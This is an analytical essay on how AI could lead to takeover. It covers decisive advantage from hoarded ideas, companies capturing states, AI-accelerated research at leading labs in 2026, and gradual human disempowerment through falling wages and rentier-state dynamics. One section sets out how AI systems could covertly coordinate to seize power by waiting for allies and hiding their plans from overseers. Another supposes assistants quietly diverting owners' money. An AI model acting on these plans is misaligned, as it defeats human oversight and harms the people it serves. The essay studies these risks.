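A reader of the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in years. If so, the two effects of faster progress cancel. Suppose the industrial world produced three important ideas a year, so a thirty-year lead meant a lead of 90 ideas, and a lead of that size is always enough to win.

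| Ideas per year | Lead needed to win | Lead from 90 hoarded ideas | Lead from 30 hoarded ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (industrial era) | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| 30 (10 times faster) | 3 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 300 (100 times faster) | 0.3 years | 0.3 years | 0.1 years |

Faster progress shortens both the lead time a project needs to gain a decisive advantage and the lead time it has. A project with 90 hoarded ideas can therefore gain one whether takeoff is fast or slow, while 30 ideas are too few in either case.

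Faster progress could still widen the leader's advantage in secret ideas. If a secret lasts two years on average before it leaks or somebody else rediscovers it, a project that makes 33 discoveries a year holds about 66 secrets at any time, and a rival that makes 30 holds about 60. If both make discoveries ten times as fast and secrets still last two years, the gap grows from 6 secrets to 60. Another reader made roughly this argument, and Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, but he wasn't sure the effect was strong enough to make up for his mistake.

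Power might also depend on the leader's *percentage* lead. In the example with mostly public ideas, the leader starts with 10 percent more ideas than the follower and after five years has only about 4 percent more. By this measure, the correction fully holds. Kokotajlo knew of no data that would settle the question. It would help to know whether the lead a country needed for conquest shrank in proportion as invention sped up.

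The model also gives every idea equal weight, but a single discovery that let one side read all its enemies' messages could be worth more than hundreds of small improvements. One reader therefore distinguished a broad advantage, spread across many capabilities, from a tall one in a single crucial capability. A slow takeoff might do little to prevent a tall advantage, because one breakthrough in that capability could be enough.

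### A company that captures a state

A company might be able to take over a state from within. In his review, Kokotajlo says he imagined a corporation gaining control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than going to war with it. He adds that AI systems would usually have taken over the company already.

This partly resolves his disagreement with Christiano, who had accepted that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily but doubted that a company could. A company that captured a state would gain an army, a legal system and the power to tax. It could tax the whole economy to fund an AI project that sold nothing, which would solve the leader's funding problem. To capture the state, the company would need an advantage only over the officials and voters who might stop it, not over the whole world. It would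 still have to deal with every other state, so capturing a middling country would not be enough.

Readers of KatjaGrace's post argued over whether Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered a large American empire with a few hundred Spaniards, set a precedent for an AI takeover. European diseases killed many of their opponents, and large numbers of local people joined the Spaniards against their own rulers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would find local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. The more the conquests depended on disease and allies, the less they show about what better technology can do alone. They are still good evidence that a small group can take over a much larger organization by exploiting its divisions.

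The people who control an AI project might also stay in charge and use the AI for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. Bostrom distinguishes the people who control a project from those who work on it, and the controlling group could be small even if the project were huge.

### AI systems that could win together

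AI systems could also gain a decisive advantage as a group, even if no single system has one. KatjaGrace notes that all the copies of an AI could collectively be far more capable than humanity without acting together, because different owners would use them for different purposes. She thinks this is the usual result when a technology spreads. Kokotajlo sees a danger that the copies stop working for their separate owners and form their own coalition, which he describes as a coup or a revolution.

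Suppose a hundred AI systems each run 0.3 percent of the world economy, and a few years later each runs 0.6 percent. None has gained on the others, but their combined share has risen from 30 to 60 percent. A reader of Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested that control of more than half of world output would probably be enough to conquer the rest by brute force, and that cleverer methods would require less. At some point during that rise, a coalition of all hundred systems might gain a decisive advantage.

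An AI system that wanted more power would have good reason to wait until enough others would join it, since people would probably shut it down if it rebelled alone. A gradual increase in what AI systems control could therefore end in a sudden seizure of power. This would require AI systems to be running a large part of the world and enough of them to want to change sides, but it would not require a fast takeoff or a leading project.

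They would also have to find out, without alerting anyone, which other systems would join, and agree on how to divide what they won. Copies of a single model might manage this easily because they have the same training and tend to reason alike, which makes them more dangerous in this respect than the same number of different models. Systems from rival companies would have more trouble, and any aligned system they approached could report them.

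### How far ahead the leading developers are

No developer has a clear public lead. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on November 9, 2026. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's lead lasted only days, until OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

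Close overall scores can hide larger differences in particular fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from valuable fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. That weakness matters for Bostrom's first step, because improving an AI involves a lot of programming. A lead in software engineering might grow into a general lead, but so far different companies lead in different fields.

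Capabilities also spread to people outside the leading companies. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leaders by some months. Bogaart and colleagues report that one of them, GLM 5.3, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input. It used published security fixes to identify the flaws they repaired, then attacked copies of the browser that had not yet been updated. Epoch couldn't repeat this with Google's Chrome browser. The result is evidence against a lasting monopoly on hacking skill, at least for this kind of attack, but it is weaker evidence about the most advanced abilities, which the leaders may keep to themselves for longer.

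Computing power spreads less easily than ideas. A country that obtains a rival's methods still needs the chips to use them. According to Epoch, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. These figures fit Christiano's view that a major power is a more plausible winner than a company. But several competing companies own the chips in the United States, so the country is not a single actor.

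### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The evidence that AI now accelerates AI research is much stronger than the evidence that anyone has a decisive lead. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

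A decisive advantage depends more on how Anthropic's pace compares with other developers' than on the pace itself. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, while METR's figure for all developers is 1.4. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Anthropic pulls ahead of the field each year by half a year of progress at the old pace. Developers moving at 1.4 times the old pace would need about four months to make that up, so after three years Anthropic would be roughly a year ahead.

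There are good reasons to be cautious about the difference. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's best public model within the same month, which would have been harder if Anthropic were really pulling away.

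The acceleration could still make a fast takeoff more likely. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

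Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if the pace of research doubles in six months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, and any number of them fits within twelve months. Diminishing returns or a bottleneck that AI couldn't speed up would break this pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the METR report as finding neither so far.

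Other tests suggest that people remain a bottleneck. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems work that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each scored 65 percent. Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An AI can speed up research a great deal while people still do the parts it does badly, but Bostrom's crossover requires it to do most of the work.

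### What the leading developers keep secret

Public scores cover only released models. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and are withholding their methods. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to newer cryptography without these weaknesses by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

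A discovery like this comes closer to a tall advantage than any benchmark score does. It could help with hacking, one of Bostrom's six abilities, and outsiders could not see it in the public rankings. But Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, so even a sole discoverer might not have been able to use them right away. Two companies also made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that neither was very far ahead.

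Companies hoard research methods too. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In Kokotajlo's model these are hoarded ideas. Anthropic can sell access to its models without revealing how it made them, so it doesn't have to give up its income to keep these ideas, which Kokotajlo feared a hoarding project might have to do. That removes one pressure that would otherwise shorten a lead. It is harder to judge how long the secrets last, since rivals may discover them independently. The cryptography case would be a useful test, but the two companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

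## How people could lose economic power

People could lose most of their economic power even if no company or AI system ever pulled far ahead of the others. Kulveit and colleagues describe a way this could happen, in which each firm picks the cheapest workers and decision-makers, and these are increasingly AI systems.

The economy currently needs people both to make things and to buy them. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and that about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. In their example, farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly because they need to earn a living, and their customers can afford it because they have jobs too. Such an economy serves people even if nobody designs it to, because firms need their work and their money.

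### Cheaper workers and cheaper decision-makers

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do both kinds of work, which would leave displaced workers with no better jobs to move to.

Firms would have other reasons to prefer AI. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety laws when they hire people, but few such rules apply to software. People may also stop learning skills before AI has mastered them. A student who expects AI to translate everything in ten years has little reason to train as a translator, so firms may run short of good translators and turn to AI sooner.

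AI could replace managers for similar reasons. Suppose a company takes 100 days to develop a product, and its managers spend 10 of those days making decisions. If AI does everything else a hundred times as fast, the product takes 10.9 days. A rival that also lets AI make the decisions, a hundred times as fast, needs one day. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that slow human decisions would hold back the whole economy, and that somebody would eventually exploit the missed opportunity. The pressure to replace managers is weaker where mistakes do more harm than delays, as they might in running a nuclear power station.

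As wages shrink relative to the economy, households account for a smaller share of spending, unless they get money some other way. Firms then make more of what other buyers want. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that mostly builds computing infrastructure for purposes that matter to no human. People would also lose ways to steer the economy deliberately. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a harmful industry that struggles to recruit people could use AI instead.

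### Labour's share of income

Economists track the importance of wages with labour's share of income, which is everything workers earn divided by the value of what the economy produces:

labour's share = (average hourly pay × hours worked) / output

Labour's share of output falls whenever output grows faster than total pay, so it can fall while workers get richer. If total pay stayed at 60 while output grew from 100 to 1,200, labour's share would drop from 60 percent to 5 percent. Economists' models differ on whether pay itself would fall.

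### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024) present an early model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do each one. In the model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

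In a simplified example, suppose there are 100 workers, each worker or machine does one unit of work a day, and every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output per day | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 80% | 900 | 500 | 5 |
| 95% | 900 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| All | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1 |

When machines can do 80 percent of the tasks and only people can do the rest, having 100 workers limits output to 500 units and leaves more than half the machines idle. One more worker would add five units, so competition among employers raises each worker's pay to five units.

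When the same machines can do 95 percent of the tasks, the remaining 5 percent occupy only 50 of the 100 workers, and the other 50 have to compete with machines. Because the workers are interchangeable, none can earn more than a machine does, so pay falls to one even though machines still cannot do every job. If people then build enough machines, the last 5 percent of tasks occupy all 100 workers again, and pay rises to 20. Pay falls back to one when machines can do everything.

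Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their full model, production does not require tasks in fixed proportions, so wages change less sharply. They simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over a steady fraction of tasks but never all of them | Rise indefinitely, at about the pace of the past century |
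| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover as the stock of machines catches up |

Wages depend heavily on whether any hard tasks remain for people. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing after full automation became possible if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, for people. But scarce minerals or land might stop growth and thereby lower wages.

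### How the cost of computing power caps wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from a world in which AI can do all work but computing power is still limited. His central result is that the cost of computing power sets a ceiling on pay:

pay for a job ≤ computing power needed to do the job × price of that computing power

If an AI system needs $15 of computing power to do what a translator does in an hour, no employer will pay a translator more than $15 an hour for the same work. The price of computing power can stay above zero because computers that are translating a novel cannot design a drug at the same time. In Restrepo's model, wages and the real price of computing power both settle at constant levels, while output keeps growing with the supply of computers.

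Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. Live performance might be supplementary and stay entirely human. Performers' pay would still have a ceiling, because above a certain wage it would be worth using computers instead.

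Restrepo's model also limits labour's share to at most *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *H* is the computing power needed to match all human work and *Q* is the computing power the economy has. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. If eight billion people each count for 10^16, *H* is 8 × 10^25, or 80,000 times the power of those computers.

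| World computing power (operations per second) | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | almost 100% |
| 10^26 | 44% |
| 10^27 | 7% |
| 10^28 | less than 1% |

Increasing computing power from 10^21 to 10^27 would take about 20 doublings. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough, and software might do the same job with much less. If AI needed only a thousandth as much, labour's share could be no higher than 7 percent once computing power reached 10^24, about ten doublings away.

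Restrepo expects wages to change smoothly if a shortage of computers delays automation, because firms would replace workers a few at a time. If computers are plentiful and missing algorithms cause the delay, wages would change abruptly. A group of workers might earn a large premium for the last task AI couldn't do, then lose all of it when someone found the right algorithm. People could therefore lose income suddenly even in a takeoff that looked continuous for the economy as a whole.

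Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computers. That is the first row of the simplified example above, where pay is 1, and pay never falls below 1 afterwards. Somebody who earned 5 or 20 would still see their pay collapse.

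Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, make a similar criticism. They consider the gains to workers "much less assured", because today's economy is already partly automated and wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo acknowledges another weakness: a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and other scarce inputs. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop workers from receiving the value of what they produce.

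AI will probably replace people slowly in many jobs, because AI that can do a task may still cost more than a person. A study of computer vision found that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Comparative advantage guarantees work but not a living wage

A common objection is that people will always have something to sell. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each does more of the work for which it gives up less than the other would.

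The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but very little about pay follows from it. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 20 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The AI gives up two reports for every meal it cooks, and the person gives up only half a report, so the person should cook. If AI systems are numerous enough to produce both goods, a meal will trade for two reports. The person can then trade two meals for four reports, instead of writing only one.

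If a person can cook two meals in an hour and an AI can cook ten, the person earns a fifth of what an hour of AI costs. That is $10 if an hour of AI costs $50, but only 20 cents if it costs $1. Trade makes the person better off in both cases, but 20 cents an hour won't pay for food and rent.

Restrepo treats AI as a large country that trades with a small one. The large country ends up making every essential good and setting the prices. Wages could still be good if computing power stays expensive because it has many valuable uses. Growiec and Prettner are more pessimistic, and expect machines eventually to undercut people on price wherever the two compete.

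### What wages and jobs look like in late 2026

American workers already receive a record low share of income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of business output at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By another measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of all domestic income in the same quarter. If that continues, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

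Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of national income came before AI could do much paid work. The share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and still 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*), but it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026). GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions, the movement of factory jobs abroad and automation, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause.

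These figures are hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' description of labour's share as remarkably stable for over a century, although the two come from different data series. A falling share also doesn't seem to end human control of the economy by itself, since the share has fallen by 13 percentage points since 1960 and people still run the economy.

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation and hours worked rose 0.2 percent. Output grew faster, by 2.3 percent, so labour's share of it fell even though workers were not getting poorer on average.

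Employers are blaming AI for more job cuts than before. The Taiwanese news summary *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026) reports that American employers attributed 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced between January and October to AI, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. But they attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI in October, and the cuts attributed to AI over the ten months amount to less than one in a thousand American jobs. Announcements are also weak evidence of causes, since a company may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, sees "relatively little displacement" so far but some signs that AI is replacing younger, less experienced workers (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

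### If wages disappear, people still own the capital

In August 2025, Tom Davidson, who built the model of a three-year takeoff, objected that Kulveit and colleagues hadn't shown why people as a whole would lose economic power. Income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, such as shares, land and computers, and those owners are people. They could use AI to invest as skilfully as anyone. Davidson accepts that competition would push people out of most jobs and decisions, but he doesn't see why it would push them out of ownership. An owner could stay competitive by letting AI make as much money as possible without supervision.

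Davidson expects economic power to become much more concentrated. Suppose the richest tenth of people earn 30 percent of all wages and own 70 percent of all capital. If labour's share of income is *s*, the richest tenth receive 0.3*s* + 0.7(1 − *s*) of total income.

| Labour's share | Richest tenth's share of income | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 54% |
| 40% | 54% | 46% |
| 20% | 62% | 38% |
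| 5% | 68% | 32% |

The assumption about capital is realistic for the United States, where the richest tenth of households own nearly three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half own 2 percent, according to 方. The poorer half would lose the most in relative terms. If they earn 20 percent of wages and own 2 percent of capital, their share of income would fall from about 13 percent to 3 percent as labour's share fell from 60 percent to 5 percent. In absolute terms, their income would still nearly triple if output grew twelvefold in the meantime.

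The table probably understates the concentration, because it holds the ownership of capital fixed. Rich people save more of their income, and the owners of AI companies might earn higher returns than everyone else. But even if the richest tenth received all the income, people would still have it, so power would be concentrated rather than lost by everyone.

### Why owning capital might not protect people

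Kulveit replied that this objection relies on everyone owning index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies, or on governments taxing AI and sharing out the money. He doubted either would be reliable.

An index fund protects its owners only if it includes the assets that gain value. During radical technological change, most of the new wealth might come from companies that didn't exist when people invested, or from new kinds of property that no fund holds. A colleague answering for Kulveit pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Such companies may sell shares to the public later, but by then early investors will have taken much of the gain.

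One reader responded that the same rules would keep most AI systems out too. If only a few people can invest in the best companies, wealth again becomes concentrated among them. This seems right as long as AI systems don't own property themselves. Kulveit's point about index funds mainly shows that ordinary savers could lose their share, and is much weaker evidence that the owners of successful companies would lose theirs.

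He also argued that property and taxation both depend on the state. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. Kulveit's colleague replied that losing property matters more to people who can't earn a wage. A worker who loses their savings can start again, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If nobody could live on wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. People would then depend on governments that might no longer need them as taxpayers.

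Davidson suggested that a government could make people less dependent on continued redistribution by taxing AI, giving everyone some of the money, and requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. Each person would then have a lasting income without needing a new government payment every year, though the government would still have to enforce their property rights.

### What it would take for everyone to lose

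The rich would lose economic power along with everyone else only if wealth went to purposes that don't benefit any person. This could happen slowly. If a fraction *x* of people's share of the world's capital goes to such purposes each year and never comes back, then after *t* years people keep (1 − *x*)^*t* of their original share.

| Lost each year | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
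| 1% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 8% | less than 1% |

An owner might overlook a loss of 2 percent a year, since investors already pay some fund managers about that much. But at that rate, people would still have 13 percent of what they started with after a century, and it would take nearly 230 years for them to fall to 1 percent.

For people's share to fall towards zero, their losses would also have to be permanent. If they recovered 4 percent of the missing capital each year, through taxes or lawsuits, their share would settle at about two-thirds. But if the capital they lost grew faster than the rest, their share would shrink faster than the table shows.

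AI systems could take some of this capital by owning property. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some may effectively own themselves, and a legal right to earn and keep money would let them save. Davidson doesn't see competition pushing towards this, though people might grant such rights out of sympathy. Davidson also argues that people can run more AI systems whenever they build more computers, so competition might push AI wages down to roughly the cost of running the systems, leaving them little to save. Governments could tax the rest. Kulveit's colleague objected that by the same logic no company could grow, since competition pushes prices down towards costs, yet some companies earn more than they spend and build a lasting advantage. He also expected AI income to be as hard to tax as corporate profits, because an AI could disguise its own consumption as a business expense.

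People might also keep their property but lose control of how AI systems spend it. An investment assistant might put a little of its owner's money into projects that it valued and the owner didn't. Kulveit compares this ownership in name only to Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the name of a king who has very little say in how it is spent. A reader objected that English kings lost their power through rebellions and an execution, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss. Davidson thinks that delegated spending would fail people this badly only if the AI systems were seriously misaligned. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects that aligned systems may perform much worse than misaligned ones. If so, competition might lead people to use misaligned systems even after researchers learned to build aligned ones.

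Finally, somebody could take people's property. If a government seized it for its rulers or their allies, people would still own it, but power would become more concentrated. Expropriation would disempower everyone only if the government, or whoever else took the property, no longer served any person. It therefore matters both how well the law could protect human owners and who controls the law.

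Davidson can imagine everyone losing power even if researchers solve alignment, but he guesses this is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit gives no probabilities, but he argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment don't require AI to be misaligned in the ordinary sense and don't end with a few people in control.

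Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit accepts that his scenarios involve misalignment if it means doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. But he thinks people could lose power even if AI did what its developers wanted and settled conflicts between their wishes tolerably well, and Davidson disagrees. On the economics alone, Davidson has the better case. Falling wages would move income to owners, but people as a whole would lose that income only if AI systems or governments also failed.

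## How governments and culture could stop depending on people

People who couldn't earn wages would depend on governments to protect their property or share out the income from AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served people partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that culture has mostly suited people because ideas could only survive and spread through human minds. AI could make both states and culture less dependent on people without anyone intending it.

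### Why rulers have needed the people they rule

A ruler who wants a strong army needs motivated recruits, and one who wants a rich economy to tax needs educated workers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this helps explain why states built schools and extended political rights. They give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies whose investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later. Taxation also gives people leverage. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that rulers who live on domestic taxes have to bargain with society more than rulers who get their money elsewhere.

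Kulveit and colleagues suspect that a government's dependence on its people may protect them even more than elections do. A democracy relies on most people paying their taxes and obeying the law without constant coercion. A dictatorship needs people to staff its secret police, and it has to fear coups and uprisings.

Governments also look after people they don't need. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, few of whom work and almost none of whom fight. Pensioners vote, and many younger people think they deserve support. So the argument that states would stop looking after people once they needed them less holds only if votes and moral norms also lose much of their force.

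### What AI could replace

If a government taxes all income at the same rate, the share of its revenue that comes from wages equals labour's share of income. If that share fell from 60 to 5 percent, the government would depend on the owners of capital for nearly all its revenue, and educating a child would do little to increase future revenue.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that people would lose power but doubts that taxation matters so much. Many Americans pay no income tax and still vote. He thinks ordinary people already have little influence, and that it comes mostly from their ability to strike, rebel or stop working if leaders ignore them. AI would weaken those threats too.

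Armed forces restrain governments because a government can't badly mistreat the population its soldiers come from, and because individual soldiers can refuse orders. Suppose a hundred units are ordered to fire on protesters, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or less than 1 percent. If a hundred copies of one AI model received the order, they would probably all react alike, so the chance that all obeyed would stay near 95 percent. The real difference is smaller, because human soldiers also influence one another. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders would refuse them everywhere at once, so the outcome would depend heavily on who trained it.

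Rulers would have other reasons to replace people. AI officials don't get tired, and if rulers can control them, they don't take bribes or build up their own power bases. AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest movement before it grew large enough to matter. A state that refused to use AI in its army or administration might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help write and interpret laws, which could become so complex that nobody could use them without AI.

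At first, much of this might look like good government. Crime and petty corruption could fall while public services improved. People would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them.

Davidson doesn't see why that would be bad if the AI were well aligned, since it could be more competent and better motivated than human officials. Citizens could have their own AI systems to explain the laws and represent their political interests. He accepts that governments would have less reason to serve ordinary people, but he expects whoever formally controls the state to stay in control, so the result would again be power concentration. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that serves only its own survival, but they explain much better why citizens would lose control of it than why presidents and generals would.

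### What happened in states that live on oil

Some governments already don't depend much on their people's work. In what political scientists call rentier states, the government gets its income largely from sources such as oil instead of from taxes on its population. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence for their argument.

Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil wealth helps autocracies survive. From 1960 to 1979, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to. Ross attributes the change to the nationalizations of the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. That income let them keep taxes low, spend more on the public and buy off possible challengers.

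A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia supports part of this explanation. Ross reports that villagers in a "taxation" condition monitored public officials more closely, while those in a "windfall" condition did not. Monitoring local officials is very different from overthrowing a dictator, but the experiment avoids a problem with comparing countries, which may differ in many ways besides oil.

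The evidence about democracies is much weaker. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it harms only those that are poor or have weak institutions. Seven studies within individual countries do find that windfalls help elected local politicians stay in office longer.

Researchers also disagree about how general the pattern is. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, but the link varied notably by region and institutions. Other researchers found that a rise in a country's oil wealth was not followed by a fall in democracy. Ross replies that dictators may need years of high income to secure their rule, so short-term changes matter little. Lall reanalysed the best-known sceptical study, using statistical estimates to fill in missing data, and found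 a negative link after the nationalizations.

The main sceptics, Smith and Waldner, argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that if oil harms democracy at all, it does so overwhelmingly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Mexico and Indonesia did so despite producing a great deal of oil. Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped new democracies last in some places.

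If oil income makes rulers less dependent on their people, losing it should make them more accountable. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this in 36 countries where production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic, though this partly reflects a general trend towards democracy. After 15 years, their democracy scores were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than the trend among these oil producers would predict. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests became more common and elections more competitive.

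On balance, the oil studies suggest that income which doesn't depend on citizens helps existing autocrats resist pressure for democracy, at least in some regions. It doesn't reliably turn established democracies into dictatorships.

### Where the comparison with oil fails

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison with oil states to AI and claims that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in "abject poverty". But according to Ross's review, there is little doubt that oil has made Saudi Arabia far richer than it would otherwise be. Oil-rich autocrats often keep people quiet by spending money on them. If AI-funded governments did the same, people might live comfortably but have very little say in government.

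AI could also end kinds of dependence that oil leaves in place.

| What a government needs people for | With plenty of oil income | With capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Much less | Much less |
| Soldiers and police | Still needs them | Might need few |
| Officials and judges | Still needs them | Might need few |
| Skilled work outside the main industry | Still needs it | Might need little |

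The last Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and still lost power in the revolution of 1979. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation that he didn't rule through or in alliance with any independent social class. An AI-run army might let a ruler stay in power without such allies. Every oil-funded government has needed people to defend it, so the oil studies can't test this possibility, and the comparison with oil understates the danger in this respect.

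In another respect, the comparison with oil may overstate the danger. Oil began to strengthen autocrats when their governments seized the industry, but private companies own most of the leading AI systems. A government that lived on taxes from a few AI companies would have to bargain with them, so power might pass to their owners instead of the ruler. But oil fields run dry, and Andersen and colleagues found that politics changed when this happened. AI income would probably keep growing, so people couldn't expect governments to need them again.

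### How harmful ideas used to die out

Cultural norms might still lead governments to treat people well. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture, too, has suited people partly because it depended on them. They describe recipes, religions, songs and ideologies as competing to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others by exploiting human weaknesses, as parasites do. But an idea that badly damaged its followers usually disappeared when their community lost out to others.

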